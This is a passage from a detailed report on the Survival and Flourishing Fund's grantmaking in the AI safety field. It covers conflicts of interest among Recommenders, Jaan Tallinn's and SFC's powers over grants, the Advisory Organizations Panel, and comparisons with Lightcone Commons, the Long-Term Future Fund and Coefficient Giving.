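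MIRI itself had also changed. It moved from technical research to public communication and policy after about 2022, but that was well before the 2024 round, so it doesn't explain much. Its new work in 2025 included a book by Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a research agenda from its governance team, and a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence.

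MIRI's finances had also become tighter. It expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million, so it may have started the year with as much as $17 million. MIRI aims to keep two years of spending in reserve, which meant $16 million for 2026 and 2027. A Recommender could reasonably have thought in 2024 that MIRI would manage without another grant, but that would have been harder to believe in 2025.

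Mowshowitz and Nell Watson both kept their seats on the three-person Freedom Track, so a change of Recommenders doesn't explain much here. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives such changes as its general reason for varying results.

These explanations, mainly the larger Freedom budget, could account for most of the increase without any favor to a colleague. Mowshowitz had also expressed a good opinion of MIRI the year before Bourgon and Soares were named as Recommenders. But a milder pressure can't be ruled out, because turning down an organization is more awkward when its chief executive is evaluating the same applications. This could affect decisions without anyone breaking a rule or even noticing.

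#### The condition on the money

The grant had an outside check because it matched donations from individual supporters. SFF's table labels only $1,392,000 of it as a Matching Pledge, but the whole $1,607,000 seems to have been matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that individual supporters gave $1,802,437 and that matching would bring the total to $3,409,437. The difference is exactly $1,607,000, so the $215,000 Speculation Grant must have been on matching terms too.

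The match was one to one, with a deadline of December 31, 2025. For a while it looked as though MIRI might lose much of the money, because it had raised only $514,853 before December 25, about a third of what it needed. It raised another $1,287,584 from that day on, including $582,427 on December 31. In January, MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million, then raised the total to $1.8 million after reconciliation.

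About 350 donors took part, 195 of them new. Their gifts aren't fully independent judgments of MIRI, because the match gave them a reason to donate. Dustin Moskovitz's gift is better evidence because he wasn't a Funder in the 2025 round and gave MIRI $10 million early in 2026, after the matching deadline. An anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million. So at least one large donor outside the round valued MIRI's work more highly, in dollars, than SFF's panel did.

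### Balsa

The second case involves much less money, but it is harder to determine how much the Recommender could have influenced the grant. Mowshowitz founded Balsa, a policy nonprofit that received $33,000 in 2024 while he was a Recommender. All of the money came from the Freedom Track, where he was one of three members.

The tables show that the people connected to MIRI could have given at most 3 percent of its grant. Mowshowitz could have given all of Balsa's grant unless he was recused, in which case the money came from Watson, the track's anonymous member, or both. The table doesn't show whether he was recused.

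Balsa's grant is weak evidence of favoritism because it was so small. It was the seventh smallest of the 80 in the table and made up 1 percent of the Freedom Track's money. A Speculator had already approved $10,000 of it, so the round added only $23,000. Someone who had about $1 million to direct and wanted to help his own charity could have sent it much more.

Mowshowitz's account of the 2024 round doesn't mention Balsa, a conflict or a recusal. His lists of charities for donors, Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) and *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), both disclose at the start that he has served as an SFF Recommender, and the 2025 list covers Balsa. This helps donors weigh his advice, but telling the panel about a conflict before it divides the money is a separate step.

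Balsa, the charity Mowshowitz founded, has no entry in the 2025 table, although he was on the Freedom Track again. This is relevant to the worry about traded favors because his track gave MIRI $1.56 million that year, while the Main Track, where MIRI's two leaders sat, gave Balsa nothing. Balsa may not have applied, however.

### Other named Recommenders

SFF publishes Recommenders' names and tracks but not their employers, board seats or projects. The table below includes only ties that the people or organizations have made public themselves. It also covers the two 2021 rounds, for which one Recommender's roles are unusually well documented.

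| Recommender | Round | Organization | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares | 2025 | MIRI | $1,607,000 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 2024 | Balsa | $33,000 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 2025 | Balsa | No entry |
| Scott Alexander | 2024 | ACX Grants | No entry |
| Oliver Habryka | Early 2021 | LessWrong | $1,055,000 |
| Oliver Habryka | Early 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $675,000 |
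| Oliver Habryka | Late 2021 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $880,000 |
| Oliver Habryka | Late 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $1,417,000 |

This table omits the eight other people SFF named in 2024 and 2025, but they may still have had ties to applicants. No names for 2026 seem to be public yet, so nobody can match that year's grants to its evaluators. SFF could make the check much easier by listing each named Recommender's current affiliations beside their name, which would take about a line per person.

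Alexander, a blogger, was on the Main Track in 2024. His blog runs ACX Grants, which funds other people's projects. ACX Grants does not appear in SFF's table, but this is weak evidence of restraint because a program like that may never have applied. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, and lists "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons for turning down good ideas.

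Habryka's second role was at the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. Its *May 2021* (2021) report lists him on its three-person regular team and mentions that the fund had applied to SFF for $1–1.5 million. The fund's next report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), records a smaller amount, $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, which matches SFF's table for the first half of that year.

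The fund did better in the second half of 2021, when it received $1,417,000, the largest grant on the list. Organizations tied to Habryka received 18 percent of the money in the first round of that year and 24 percent in the second.

Those are large shares for one Recommender's affiliations. If the panel treated Habryka's ties as conflicts, the Long-Term Future Fund's grant depended on the judgment of the other five Recommenders. In the late 2021 round, the panel also recused Mowshowitz from Lightcone, though his tie was much weaker than Habryka's role running it. That would have left at most four of the six to recommend Lightcone's $880,000. There is no public record of how the panel treated Habryka, so this is only what the rule implies.

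#### Applicants without a connection

None of these sums proves favoritism. The tables omit rejected applicants, so they don't show how similar organizations with no one on the panel fared.

A full list of applicants would help less than one might hope. Suppose 150 applications reached a round, 88 got money, and five of the 150 came from organizations with someone on the panel. If the connection made no difference, the chance that all five succeed is about

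$$\left(\frac{88}{150}\right)^5 \approx 7\%$$

So even without favoritism, three or more of the five connected organizations would get grants about two times in three, and it would be only moderately surprising if all five did. Detecting anything but blatant favoritism would take several years of data.

The comparison would also be hard to interpret because connected organizations should win somewhat more often even if the panel ignores the connection. Tallinn picks Recommenders because he thinks they have good judgment about the field, and people with good judgment probably work at better organizations than the average applicant. To separate favoritism from quality, someone would have to compare the same organization's ratings in years with and without its own person on the panel, and from Recommenders who had never met that person. SFF's app has the ratings for such a test.

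It would be more useful for SFF to publish how much each Recommender directed to organizations with a declared tie to a panel member. SFF could do this for those organizations only, replacing names with labels such as "Recommender 3". Outsiders could then see whether nearly all the money came from one colleague of the member with the tie or whether several had reached the same view. Because a track has so few members, SFF would need their consent.

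### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone is a special case because its connection to SFF doesn't depend on who sits on a particular panel. Lightcone's head, Habryka, is one of the five people SFF credits with developing the S-Process. He isn't among the named Recommenders for 2024 or 2025.

These are Lightcone's amounts from the two 2021 rounds and the two most recent rounds with full tables. The early 2021 entry is for LessWrong, the online forum that the same team runs.

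| Round | Recommended | Share of the round | Multiple of the average recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2021 | $1,055,000 | 10.8% | 3.0 |
| Late 2021 | $880,000 | 9.2% | 1.6 |
| 2024 | $513,500 | 2.7% | 2.2 |
| 2025 | $1,311,000 | 3.8% | 3.4 |

Lightcone received a much larger share of the funding when Habryka was a Recommender, but shares were larger for everyone in the 2021 rounds, which funded only 28 and 17 organizations. Compared with the average recipient, Lightcone did best in 2025, when he wasn't named as a Recommender, and worst in late 2021, when he was. Four rounds are too few to settle whether his role increased Lightcone's funding, but nothing in them suggests that it did.

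In 2025 Lightcone received $1,245,000 from the Main Track and only $26,000 from the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz, whose friendship with a Lightcone employee led to his recusal in 2021, was on the Freedom Track. MIRI's money likewise came almost entirely from the track where its leaders didn't sit. Recusals would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary differences in taste, since the Main Track also gave Metaculus, a forecasting site, eight times as much as the Freedom Track did.

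An applicant who helped build the S-Process could benefit from that experience even without being a Recommender. A developer knows how the app turns a marginal utility function into dollars, and so which amounts and explanations are likely to help. This advantage was probably larger before Mowshowitz described the process publicly in 2021. It doesn't require access to anyone's ratings, and there is no public evidence that Habryka has had such access as an applicant.

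SFF has also supported the work of another developer, Andrew Critch. In early 2021 its panel recommended $898,000 for his research at the University of California, Berkeley, the fifth-largest grant in that round.

#### Money that passes through Lightcone

Lightcone also receives money on behalf of other grantees. In 2025 there were four:

| Grantee | Recommended |
| --- | --- |
| AI Lab Watch | $371,000 |
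| Missing Measures | $338,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| Total | $1,197,000 |

Including its own grant, Lightcone was the receiving charity for $2.5 million, or 7 percent of everything SFF recommended that year. Four of the grants, totaling $1,197,000, were for other people's work, so the $2.5 million overstates Lightcone's gain. If Lightcone charged a sponsor's fee of 5 percent, which is an assumption and not its published rate, it would receive about $60,000 from those four grants.

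The hosting arrangement could still create a conflict of interest. A Recommender who is too close to Lightcone to judge its application might also be too close to judge a researcher whose grant Lightcone administers. SFF's public documents don't address this, just as they don't address it for MIRI and the Eisenstat program. A sensible rule would probably treat hosting as a weaker tie than employment and require Recommenders to disclose it, but not always to recuse themselves.

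Lightcone depends on SFF's goodwill more than a group with many large donors would, so a wrong decision by SFF in either direction would affect Lightcone more than it would affect most applicants. Habryka's fundraising post, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (2025), attributes cuts by institutional funders to political constraints rather than doubts about Lightcone's effectiveness. If that is right, SFF may be filling a gap that others left for bad reasons.

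SFF made $500,000 of the $1,311,000 grant a Matching Pledge at 25 cents per outside dollar, so Lightcone had to raise $2 million elsewhere by March 31, 2026, to collect the full $500,000. Lightcone needed four outside dollars for each of Tallinn's, compared with one for MIRI, but the requirement covered only about two fifths of Lightcone's grant.

### Effective altruist organizations in 2021

A panel can also be connected to applicants through a shared movement. Mowshowitz found that most of the money in the late 2021 round went to applications with effective altruist branding in their titles. Whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for that round supports this finding depends a lot on what counts as such branding.

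| Grants counted | Amount | Share of the round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-Term Future Fund and EA Infrastructure Fund only | $2.12 million | 22% |
| All grants paid through charities with "effective altruism" in their names | $4.81 million | 50% |
| The same grants plus Lightcone | $5.69 million | 59% |

Mowshowitz explicitly included Lightcone, so his "majority" matches the last row. Without Lightcone, the share is barely over half.

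Application titles combined a project's name with that of the charity that would receive its grant, such as "Alpenglow@CEA" for a British policy group whose money went through the Centre for Effective Altruism. The branding therefore partly reflects which charity processed the grant. Alpenglow and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which used the same charity, account for $1.48 million of the middle row. Being hosted by a movement's charity ties a project to the movement, but less closely than running the movement's funds would.

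Mowshowitz's broader point was that the other five Recommenders worked largely within effective altruist frameworks, whether or not they would have called themselves effective altruists, and that only one of them shared many of his concerns. A recusal rule would not address this, because a shared way of judging projects isn't a conflict of interest. Tallinn could counter it only by choosing different people or giving them different instructions, as he later did with the specialized tracks.

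This concentration had mostly disappeared by 2025. The five organizations in the middle row are the two funds, the Center on Long-Term Risk, Alpenglow (now the Centre for Long-Term Resilience) and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their combined share fell from 50 percent to 4 percent in 2025, when the two funds had no entries and the other three received a total of $1.52 million. Only one 2025 grant, of $117,000, went to a charity with "effective altruism" in its name.

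## Powers outside the Recommenders' round

The Recommenders' numbers determine most of the amounts in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant tables. But other people can add, resize or stop grants, and outsiders learn even less about their reasons than about the Recommenders'.

### Tallinn's final say

Funders "always have final say" over whether to carry out a recommendation, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's description of the S-Process. Tallinn can therefore refuse to pay a recommended grant, as well as adjust amounts and add grants. The Fund's 2025 announcement also warns that he might not complete a grant if the arrangements are difficult or take too long. A recommended charity would be wise to wait for at least a firm payment date before hiring anyone.

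One of Tallinn's additions is public. In the second half of 2023, he made what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls a "unilateral grant" to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SFF's announcement gives a combined total of $2.51 million for this grant and Speculation Grants that exceeded their final recommendations, so the grant can't have been larger than that.

A donor who had to accept every result would probably offer less money. Tallinn's final say is also a safeguard, since he can cut a grant that looks like a favor between colleagues. But it means applicants can win over the Recommenders and still lose the money.

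In 2026 a second donor supplied nearly half the money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of that year's grants, the amounts that appear to be Dustin Moskovitz's total about $29.0 million, and Tallinn's about $34.1 million. The split between them varied by grant. Dovetail, a research group, got $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz, while Oath Technologies got $2.73 million from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz. The list doesn't show whether Moskovitz could adjust amounts by hand as Tallinn can.

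### Grants without applications

Since 2024 SFF has also had an Initiative Committee, which looks for projects itself and doesn't take applications. Its discussions include Tallinn, the SFF advisors Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters who approve or disapprove each grant. SFF's *Initiative Committee* page gives an email address for suggestions but describes it as "by-default unresponsive", and advises people with a proposal to apply to the S-Process instead.

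The committee's published list has 28 grants, all from 2024, worth $16.6 million. (Two entries of $100,000 are identical, so one may be a duplicate.) Seven recipients account for more than two thirds of the money:

| Recipient | What it is | Total in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MILA | AI research institute in Montreal | $4,000,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | The organization behind LessWrong | $1,920,000 |
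| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy group | $1,300,000 |
| HitRecord | Media company, for an AI safety project | $1,200,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Policy group | $1,000,000 |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Group working on public input into AI | $1,000,000 |
| Signal Foundation | Charity behind the Signal messaging app | $1,000,000 |

SFF's two grant rounds that year distributed $24.0 million. About two fifths of the combined money therefore went through a process that did not accept applications.

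The committee can fund organizations that would never apply to SFF. The Signal Foundation and Our World in Data, a statistics website that got $300,000, are plausible examples. Recipients also avoid the work of applying and the wait for a round. But an unknown group has no way to apply to the committee, however good its plan is, so being known is a bigger advantage here than in the S-Process.

Some of the money went to people and groups already close to SFF. The 2024 round recommended $513,500 for Lightcone, whose head helped develop the S-Process, and the committee gave it almost four times that amount. The round's table therefore greatly understates Tallinn's support for Lightcone that year. The Recommenders may have recommended less because they knew the committee was funding Lightcone, but the lists don't give the order of the decisions.

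The committee's list also includes a $200,000 "unconditional gift" to Zvi Mowshowitz, who was a Recommender in 2024 and 2025. A Recommender who has received a large gift from Tallinn may find it harder to disagree with him, though such a gift doesn't tie the Recommender to any applicant, and there is no evidence that this one affected Mowshowitz's judgments. A note beside Mowshowitz's name in the round's announcement would have let readers weigh this for themselves.

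Tallinn can also give money through prizes. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) is offering a prize of $5–20 million, advertised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for starting security inspections between leading AI labs. Tallinn has committed at least $5 million, plus another $5 million if other donors contribute $10 million.

### SFC's right to refuse

SFC, the company that runs the S-Process, can object to a proposed grant and decline to facilitate it. It says it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps arrange. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, SFC is most likely to object when it believes the risk of harm outweighs the benefits.

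The S-Process needs a check like this because one enthusiast can be enough to get a project funded. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of twelve Recommenders has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking it for an excellent one. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

Recommenders can't stop a colleague from funding a project, as Mowshowitz found in 2021 when he objected to the AI Objectives Institute. The institute received another $312,000 in 2026. Mowshowitz may have been wrong about it, but he couldn't have stopped the 2021 grant even if he was right.

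It's unclear whether a refusal by SFC is final. The money belongs to Tallinn, so he could presumably pay a charity some other way. Companies depend on SFC more than charities do because it pays their grants, and SFC also processes the Initiative Committee's grants. A lasting disagreement between Tallinn and SFC seems unlikely because he is its main client. Most applicants would probably not get a grant if SFC objected.

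Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) also keeps some control after paying. Its example award letter requires a recipient to get written consent before spending the money on anything but the agreed purpose, and has a space for any reports SFC wants. The letter also states that Tallinn and SFC "assume no responsibility" for what the recipient does. *SFC Grant Terms and Conditions* contains the same disclaimer for SFC alone.

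This disclaimer is compatible with taking responsibility for a grant's effects, because it is about who pays if somebody sues. SFC can refuse to cover a company's legal costs and still refuse to fund a project that it thinks is dangerous.

### The Advisory Organizations Panel

In 2026 SFC started asking outside organizations for help with disputed grants. It set up the Advisory Organizations Panel by inviting groups it trusted and had recommended for funding or worked with before. SFC asked the groups that joined to review 30 to 35 proposed grants, give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and add any comments.

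The panel reviewed a number of proposals equal to more than a quarter of the 115 entries in SFF's list for the 2026 main round, although some of the proposals may have been for Speculation Grants or may never have reached the list.

Nine organizations take part. Four agreed to let SFC name them:

- the Center for AI Safety
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley
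- FAR AI
- the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works on technology policy

The other five are anonymous. SFC expects to invite new and different organizations over time, depending on the advice it needs.

SFC typically tells Speculators and Recommenders how many positive and negative opinions a proposed grant received. It shows each member organization's response only to SFC staff and Funders, so that members can speak freely. This protects a member from an angry applicant, but not from Tallinn, who may be deciding on that member's grant. A member that thinks one of Tallinn's favorite projects is harmful therefore has some reason to abstain.

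#### The mistaken veto

SFC's early messages to Speculators and Recommenders wrongly described the panel as more of a decision-making body, whose members voted on proposed grants and could approve or veto them. SFC now says that the panel has no decision-making power and no formal role in the S-Process, and that its opinions don't bind SFC. SFC attributes the mistake to "internal confusion" about the panel's proper role, for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility.

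The admission is unusually frank, but the error could have changed decisions. A Speculator who expected a veto might have funded a safer application instead of a controversial one. Recommenders might have done the same, or they might have worried less about harm because they thought somebody else would catch it.

SFC last updated its account of the panel on September 9, 2026. This was four months after the Speculators' last day to approve grants for the main round, and in the month when SFF expected to announce the results. SFC may have corrected the mistake privately much earlier. The correction also leaves some doubt about the panel's power, because SFC used the panel's opinions in deciding which grants to facilitate. If SFC nearly always followed the majority, the panel had nearly a veto in practice.

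No public source seems to name a grant that SFC stopped, with or without the panel's advice. Nobody outside SFF and SFC seems to have commented publicly on the panel either, so the criticisms of its design below are inferences from SFC's description.

### Competitors as advisers

The panel's members know the field, so they may notice problems that a Recommender who spends half an hour on an application would probably miss. For example, an organization that works on AI policy may know that a proposed campaign would upset a delicate negotiation, or that a similar one has already backfired. Asking nine organizations also makes SFC less dependent on the opinion of any one of them.

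But three of the four named members got SFF money in the same year that they advised SFC:

| Named member | Recommended in 2025 | Listed for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Safety | $289,000 | $492,000 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | No entry | No entry |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $875,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 | $1,039,000 |
| Total | $1,985,000 | $2,406,000 |

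The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's sister organization, got another $772,000 in 2025 and has no entry for 2026. Even excluding it, the named members' share of the main round fell from 5.8 to 3.8 percent. The figures therefore provide no evidence that joining the panel led to more funding, although they leave out five members and don't show how much anyone asked for.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI has a different tie to SFF. Critch, who set up SFF and sits in on the Initiative Committee's discussions, works part-time at the Center. The Center is therefore less independent of SFF than its missing entries suggest, but no public evidence connects his job there to SFC's invitation.

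The direct financial reward for blocking a rival would be small. If SFC refused a $500,000 grant and the money went to the other recipients in proportion to their grants, the Foundation for American Innovation, with 1.6 percent of the 2026 main round, would gain about $8,000. A member could gain much more over several years if the rival shrank or closed, because both may compete for the same donors, staff and influence.

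Honest disagreement is probably a bigger problem than sabotage. Organizations working on the same issue often have different strategies, and each may sincerely believe the others' approaches do damage. A think tank that works quietly with lawmakers could see a protest group as a threat to its work. If it warned against the group, it might be right, but it would also be favoring its own strategy.

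A simple count of opinions doesn't show which members have a stake in the decision. Suppose five members oppose a grant, three support it and one abstains. If two of the opponents compete with the applicant, the members without a stake are split three to three. SFC and Tallinn can see who gave which opinion and discount those of the two competitors, but a Recommender sees only that five members oppose the grant and three support it.

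Panel members can abstain, but SFC's description of the panel doesn't mention a rule requiring them to do so when they compete or work with an applicant. SFC could extend the Recommenders' 2021 rule to the panel by asking each member to declare its ties to an applicant before giving an opinion. Competition would need a narrow definition, since almost every AI safety group competes with the others for money in some sense. A rule covering current partners and groups working on the same project or policy would catch the clearest cases.

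### What applicants would learn

Applicants have agreed to let other organizations see their material. In its information for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reserves the right to show an application to "anyone we choose to enlist" in evaluating it, which could include a competitor on the panel. How much of each application panel members saw isn't public, but a group with an unpublished research idea has reason to be careful about what it writes. The form does ask applicants about their sharing preferences.

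SFC doesn't list applicants among those who see the panel's opinions. If SFC stops a grant before SFF publishes its table, the applicant probably counts as having no recommendation, and SFF gives such applicants no feedback. The applicant might never learn that the Recommenders had wanted to fund them.

This is worse than an ordinary rejection without feedback. If SFC considers the project dangerous, new Recommenders won't help, and the applicant could keep applying for years without knowing what the obstacle is. The objection could also rest on a factual mistake that the applicant could correct in one email.

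SFC has reasons to keep quiet, since the details might reveal who objected, and some concerns could be sensitive, such as a fear that a project would help somebody misuse a technology. But SFC could tell an applicant that it had declined a grant because of possible harm, and name the general kind of harm, without mentioning the panel. It could also publish the number of grants it declines each year, which would at least show how often it uses this power.

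SFC expects to refuse more AI grants and consult the panel more often if what it calls "AI-related chaos" increases, and to do both less if that chaos decreases.

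## How other funders handle feedback, speed and conflicts

Any funder in a field as small as AI safety has to use evaluators who know some of the applicants, and none can study hundreds of applications closely. Comparing SFF with other funders helps show which problems come from these limits and which come from SFF's own choices. Lightcone Commons is the closest comparison because it uses a version of the S-Process and three of its evaluators have also been SFF Recommenders.

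### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is an online platform where donors share applications, evaluations and the cost of grants. Oliver Habryka's team at Lightcone Infrastructure launched it in 2026, after helping to develop the software for SFF. According to the platform's announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Donors can rank evaluators, projects or both, and the software calculates who pays for what.

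Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose donor A has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while donor B has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and B alone pays the next $50,000. A therefore pays about $67,000 and B about $83,000.

Donors can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money, and can leave at any time until they lock in their final amounts. This made the size of the first round uncertain. Tallinn offered $10 million on the condition that others put in $10 million. The other donors on the tentative list accounted for about $14.3 million, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. If Moskovitz had left, the others' total would have fallen just short of the $10 million Tallinn required.

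Lightcone Commons bars donors from future rounds if they don't pay within two months of locking in. According to the announcement, applicants should expect the money within one month. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million and planned to announce its recommendations by October 23. The platform's home page, *The commons without the tragedy*, now reports that the first round's grants are decided.

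#### A shorter application

Applying takes "a few minutes", according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. The form has four required parts: the work, the use of the money, the people involved and logistical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting. A few minutes is hardly enough to make a good case for a six-figure grant, though, and applicants have the same incentive as at SFF to write more than the minimum.

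The process removes more work for independent researchers, who don't need to find a fiscal sponsor first because Lightcone Commons provides one if their work qualifies as charitable. Some groups don't have to fill in the form, since the platform imports recent applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai. The platform also has a themed fund for work on epistemics, sponsored by Ought. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* says that the same application also enters the standard round. SFF's theme rounds, by contrast, require a separate project.

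The Centre for Effective Altruism used a short application form when it ran a small grants program. Its *Effective Altruism Grants project update* acknowledges that the form left too little space to make the case for projects that are hard to describe briefly, so the center asked for more information when it couldn't judge an application. SFF could likewise request pay lists and organization charts only when it needs them to judge an application, instead of collecting them from everyone.

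#### Who reads the applications

SFF's Recommenders had more to read in 2026 than they could manage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was a Recommender again that year, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that over 200 applications remained after the first screening, and that each Recommender was supposed to spend 30 hours on the round. That is at most nine minutes per application, including meetings. Mowshowitz spent longer and still felt "starved for time". He says the process was under a lot of strain, partly because SFF asked Recommenders to go through all the applications several times. He also thinks the specific criticisms in another post, by someone he calls Zack, are valid, though his overall view of SFF remains positive.

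Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can ignore applications outside their expertise and don't have to attend meetings. Mowshowitz plans to skip most projects outside his core areas. This lets him read the others more carefully, but an unusual project may get no evaluator. At SFF, as Habryka understands it, at least one evaluator investigates every application in the round.

Lightcone Commons doesn't require a Speculation Grant, so no outside backer has to approve an application before evaluators can consider it. But its staff read each application first and give it ratings of one to five stars. They also attach a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. A reader of the announcement asked whether staff opinions would influence which applications get funded. They could, since evaluators are free to skip applications and will probably skip those with one star first.

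#### Paying evaluators

Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money that donors direct through them, and the platform takes another 3 percent. If donors sent $20 million through ten evaluators, each would earn $40,000 on average. Habryka expects a new evaluator to work at least 60 to 80 hours in their first round, including time to learn the process.

Evaluators earn the same fee whichever organization gets the money, so the fee doesn't reward them for favoring friends. But it does reward them for pleasing donors, and an evaluator loses income by advising a donor to keep the money for next year because most of the applications are weak.

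### How long applicants wait

Lightcone Commons plans to run a round every three months and answer applicants two months after each deadline. An applicant who is ready at a random time would wait 3.5 months for an answer on average and five at worst, compared with 11 and 17 months under SFF's 2026 calendar. One reader still objected that up to five months was slow compared with other grantmakers and startup investors.

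Habryka replied that only the first round needed to close so early, and that later waits should average about two months. He hopes to switch to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, which would cut the average to two or three weeks. His plans also include direct grants, which work much like Speculation Grants and could reach some projects within one or two weeks. The second round's answers, due around January 23, 2027, will be the first indication of whether the platform can keep up a quarterly schedule with evaluators who have other jobs.

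Habryka's team had already tried a faster process. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023) told applicants the form should take one or two hours, and offered weekly office hours and co-working sessions for people who might overthink it. About five evaluators judged the applications, and the goal was to decide within 60 days. The program accounted for 45 percent of the $21.29 million the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute in the second half of 2023. So Tallinn had put millions of dollars through a shorter process before SFF cut its general rounds to one a year. Lightspeed doesn't appear in SFF's later totals, and SFF's announcements don't explain why.

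The Long-Term Future Fund reviews applications on a rolling basis. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, 2023) reports a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023, while applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The median doesn't show how long the slowest responses took. The fund's speed also depended on having money, and the report disclosed that it had temporarily put on hold about 40 percent of the grants above its bar, starting with the weakest. One person who had applied at the end of April commented on the report that they had heard nothing, neither a rejection nor a notice of the delay.

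Astralis Foundation runs a call on middle powers and AI with Macroscopic Ventures, and expects the first application to take under an hour for someone who already has a project idea. It assesses applications as they arrive, and plans to reply within four weeks and decide within eight. The call closed on October 23, 2026, so people who applied on the last day may have to wait until December 18 for a decision. Astralis has an easier task than SFF because all its applications are on one topic.

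A large annual round can also be fairly quick. The OpenAI Foundation's fund for community nonprofits closed applications on July 15, 2026, according to *Committing to communities* (2026). *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced 163 recipients of $50 million on October 1, just over 11 weeks later. That is more grants than SFF listed for its 2026 main round, in about half of the five months SFF allows. But OpenAI's fund supports established American charities, which are probably easier to check than new research groups, and evaluating their work takes less specialized knowledge.

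### Which ties count as conflicts

Neither Lightcone Commons' announcement nor its applicant FAQ requires evaluators to declare a conflict or stay out of a decision. The announcement says the platform does not restrict which organizations they may recommend. The evaluators it names include Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Habryka himself. The published terms would allow Soares to rank MIRI first and Habryka to rank Lightcone first.

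Lightcone Commons relies on donors to notice evaluators' conflicts of interest. By default, all donors and evaluators can see each evaluator's ranking, so a donor who sees MIRI at the top of Soares's list can discount that ranking or give through another evaluator. Lightcone Commons advises donors who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours on the evaluations, recorded debates and the evaluators' other writing, though some will presumably spend less. The public can't check a ranking for conflicts unless the evaluator chooses to publish it.

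Habryka also has more roles in SFF's process than anyone except perhaps Tallinn. He selects all evaluators whom donors don't bring themselves, and he can remove a donor from a round if the donors can't agree on their final amounts. A written rule for his own case would be very easy to add.

#### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft

The most detailed public rule is a draft, Long-Term Future Fund's *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*. It supplemented another draft, by the Centre for Effective Altruism, on ties to a fund member's own organization. Together they settle several cases that the public account of SFF's rule leaves open:

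| Tie to the applicant | What the drafts required |
| --- | --- |
| Current employer, or one from the past 12 months | Recusal |
| Board seat or substantial financial interest | Recusal |
| Current romantic partner, one from the past year, or close family | Recusal |
| Housemate | Public disclosure if the member takes part and the fund makes the grant |
| Close friend, or partner on a significant project | Disclosure |
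| Ordinary friend | Nothing |

The draft estimates that a close friend is someone a member spends around four hours a month with, alone or in a small group. It also lists competition with an applicant as a reason to consider disclosure. A member with a tie to an organization could answer questions about it neutrally, but couldn't propose a grant to it or argue for one. Members largely decided for themselves whether to step aside, except in cases that required recusal. The fund would generally not publish recusals.

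Some readers thought this was too lax and that members should always recuse themselves from decisions about close friends. One argued that recusal does little harm, because the other members can still vote and the conflicted member can still share information. The fund member who wrote the draft replied that in practice such grants tend not to be approved. Usually only one or two people on the fund knew enough to judge a project, they worked part-time, and the whole group could spend no more than an hour on each grant. Strict recusal would therefore punish applicants for getting to know a grantmaker.

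This argument is weaker for SFF because any one of its twelve Recommenders in 2025 could fund a project alone. But with nine minutes per application, few of them will know any given project well, so the argument still partly applies.

It isn't clear whether the fund adopted the draft or what rule it uses now.

#### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's conflict of interest policy covers ties to family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and sources of financial support. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, a 2025 version from before the funder changed its name to Coefficient Giving, requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of such ties and update it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and chooses a remedy for each serious conflict. The investigator may have to inform the people who approve the grant, let an independent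 reviewer evaluate it or stay out of the grant entirely. Failing to disclose a conflict can count against an employee's performance.

The summary doesn't mention publishing the conflicts behind particular grants. In the debate on the Long-Term Future Fund's draft, its author said that Open Philanthropy had stopped disclosing most conflicts because the downsides were too great. Another participant trusted Open Philanthropy's work less as a result, but thought Open Philanthropy had a better excuse than the fund. It mainly advised a few donors who could ask for private details, while people who gave to the Long-Term Future Fund had to rely on what the fund published.

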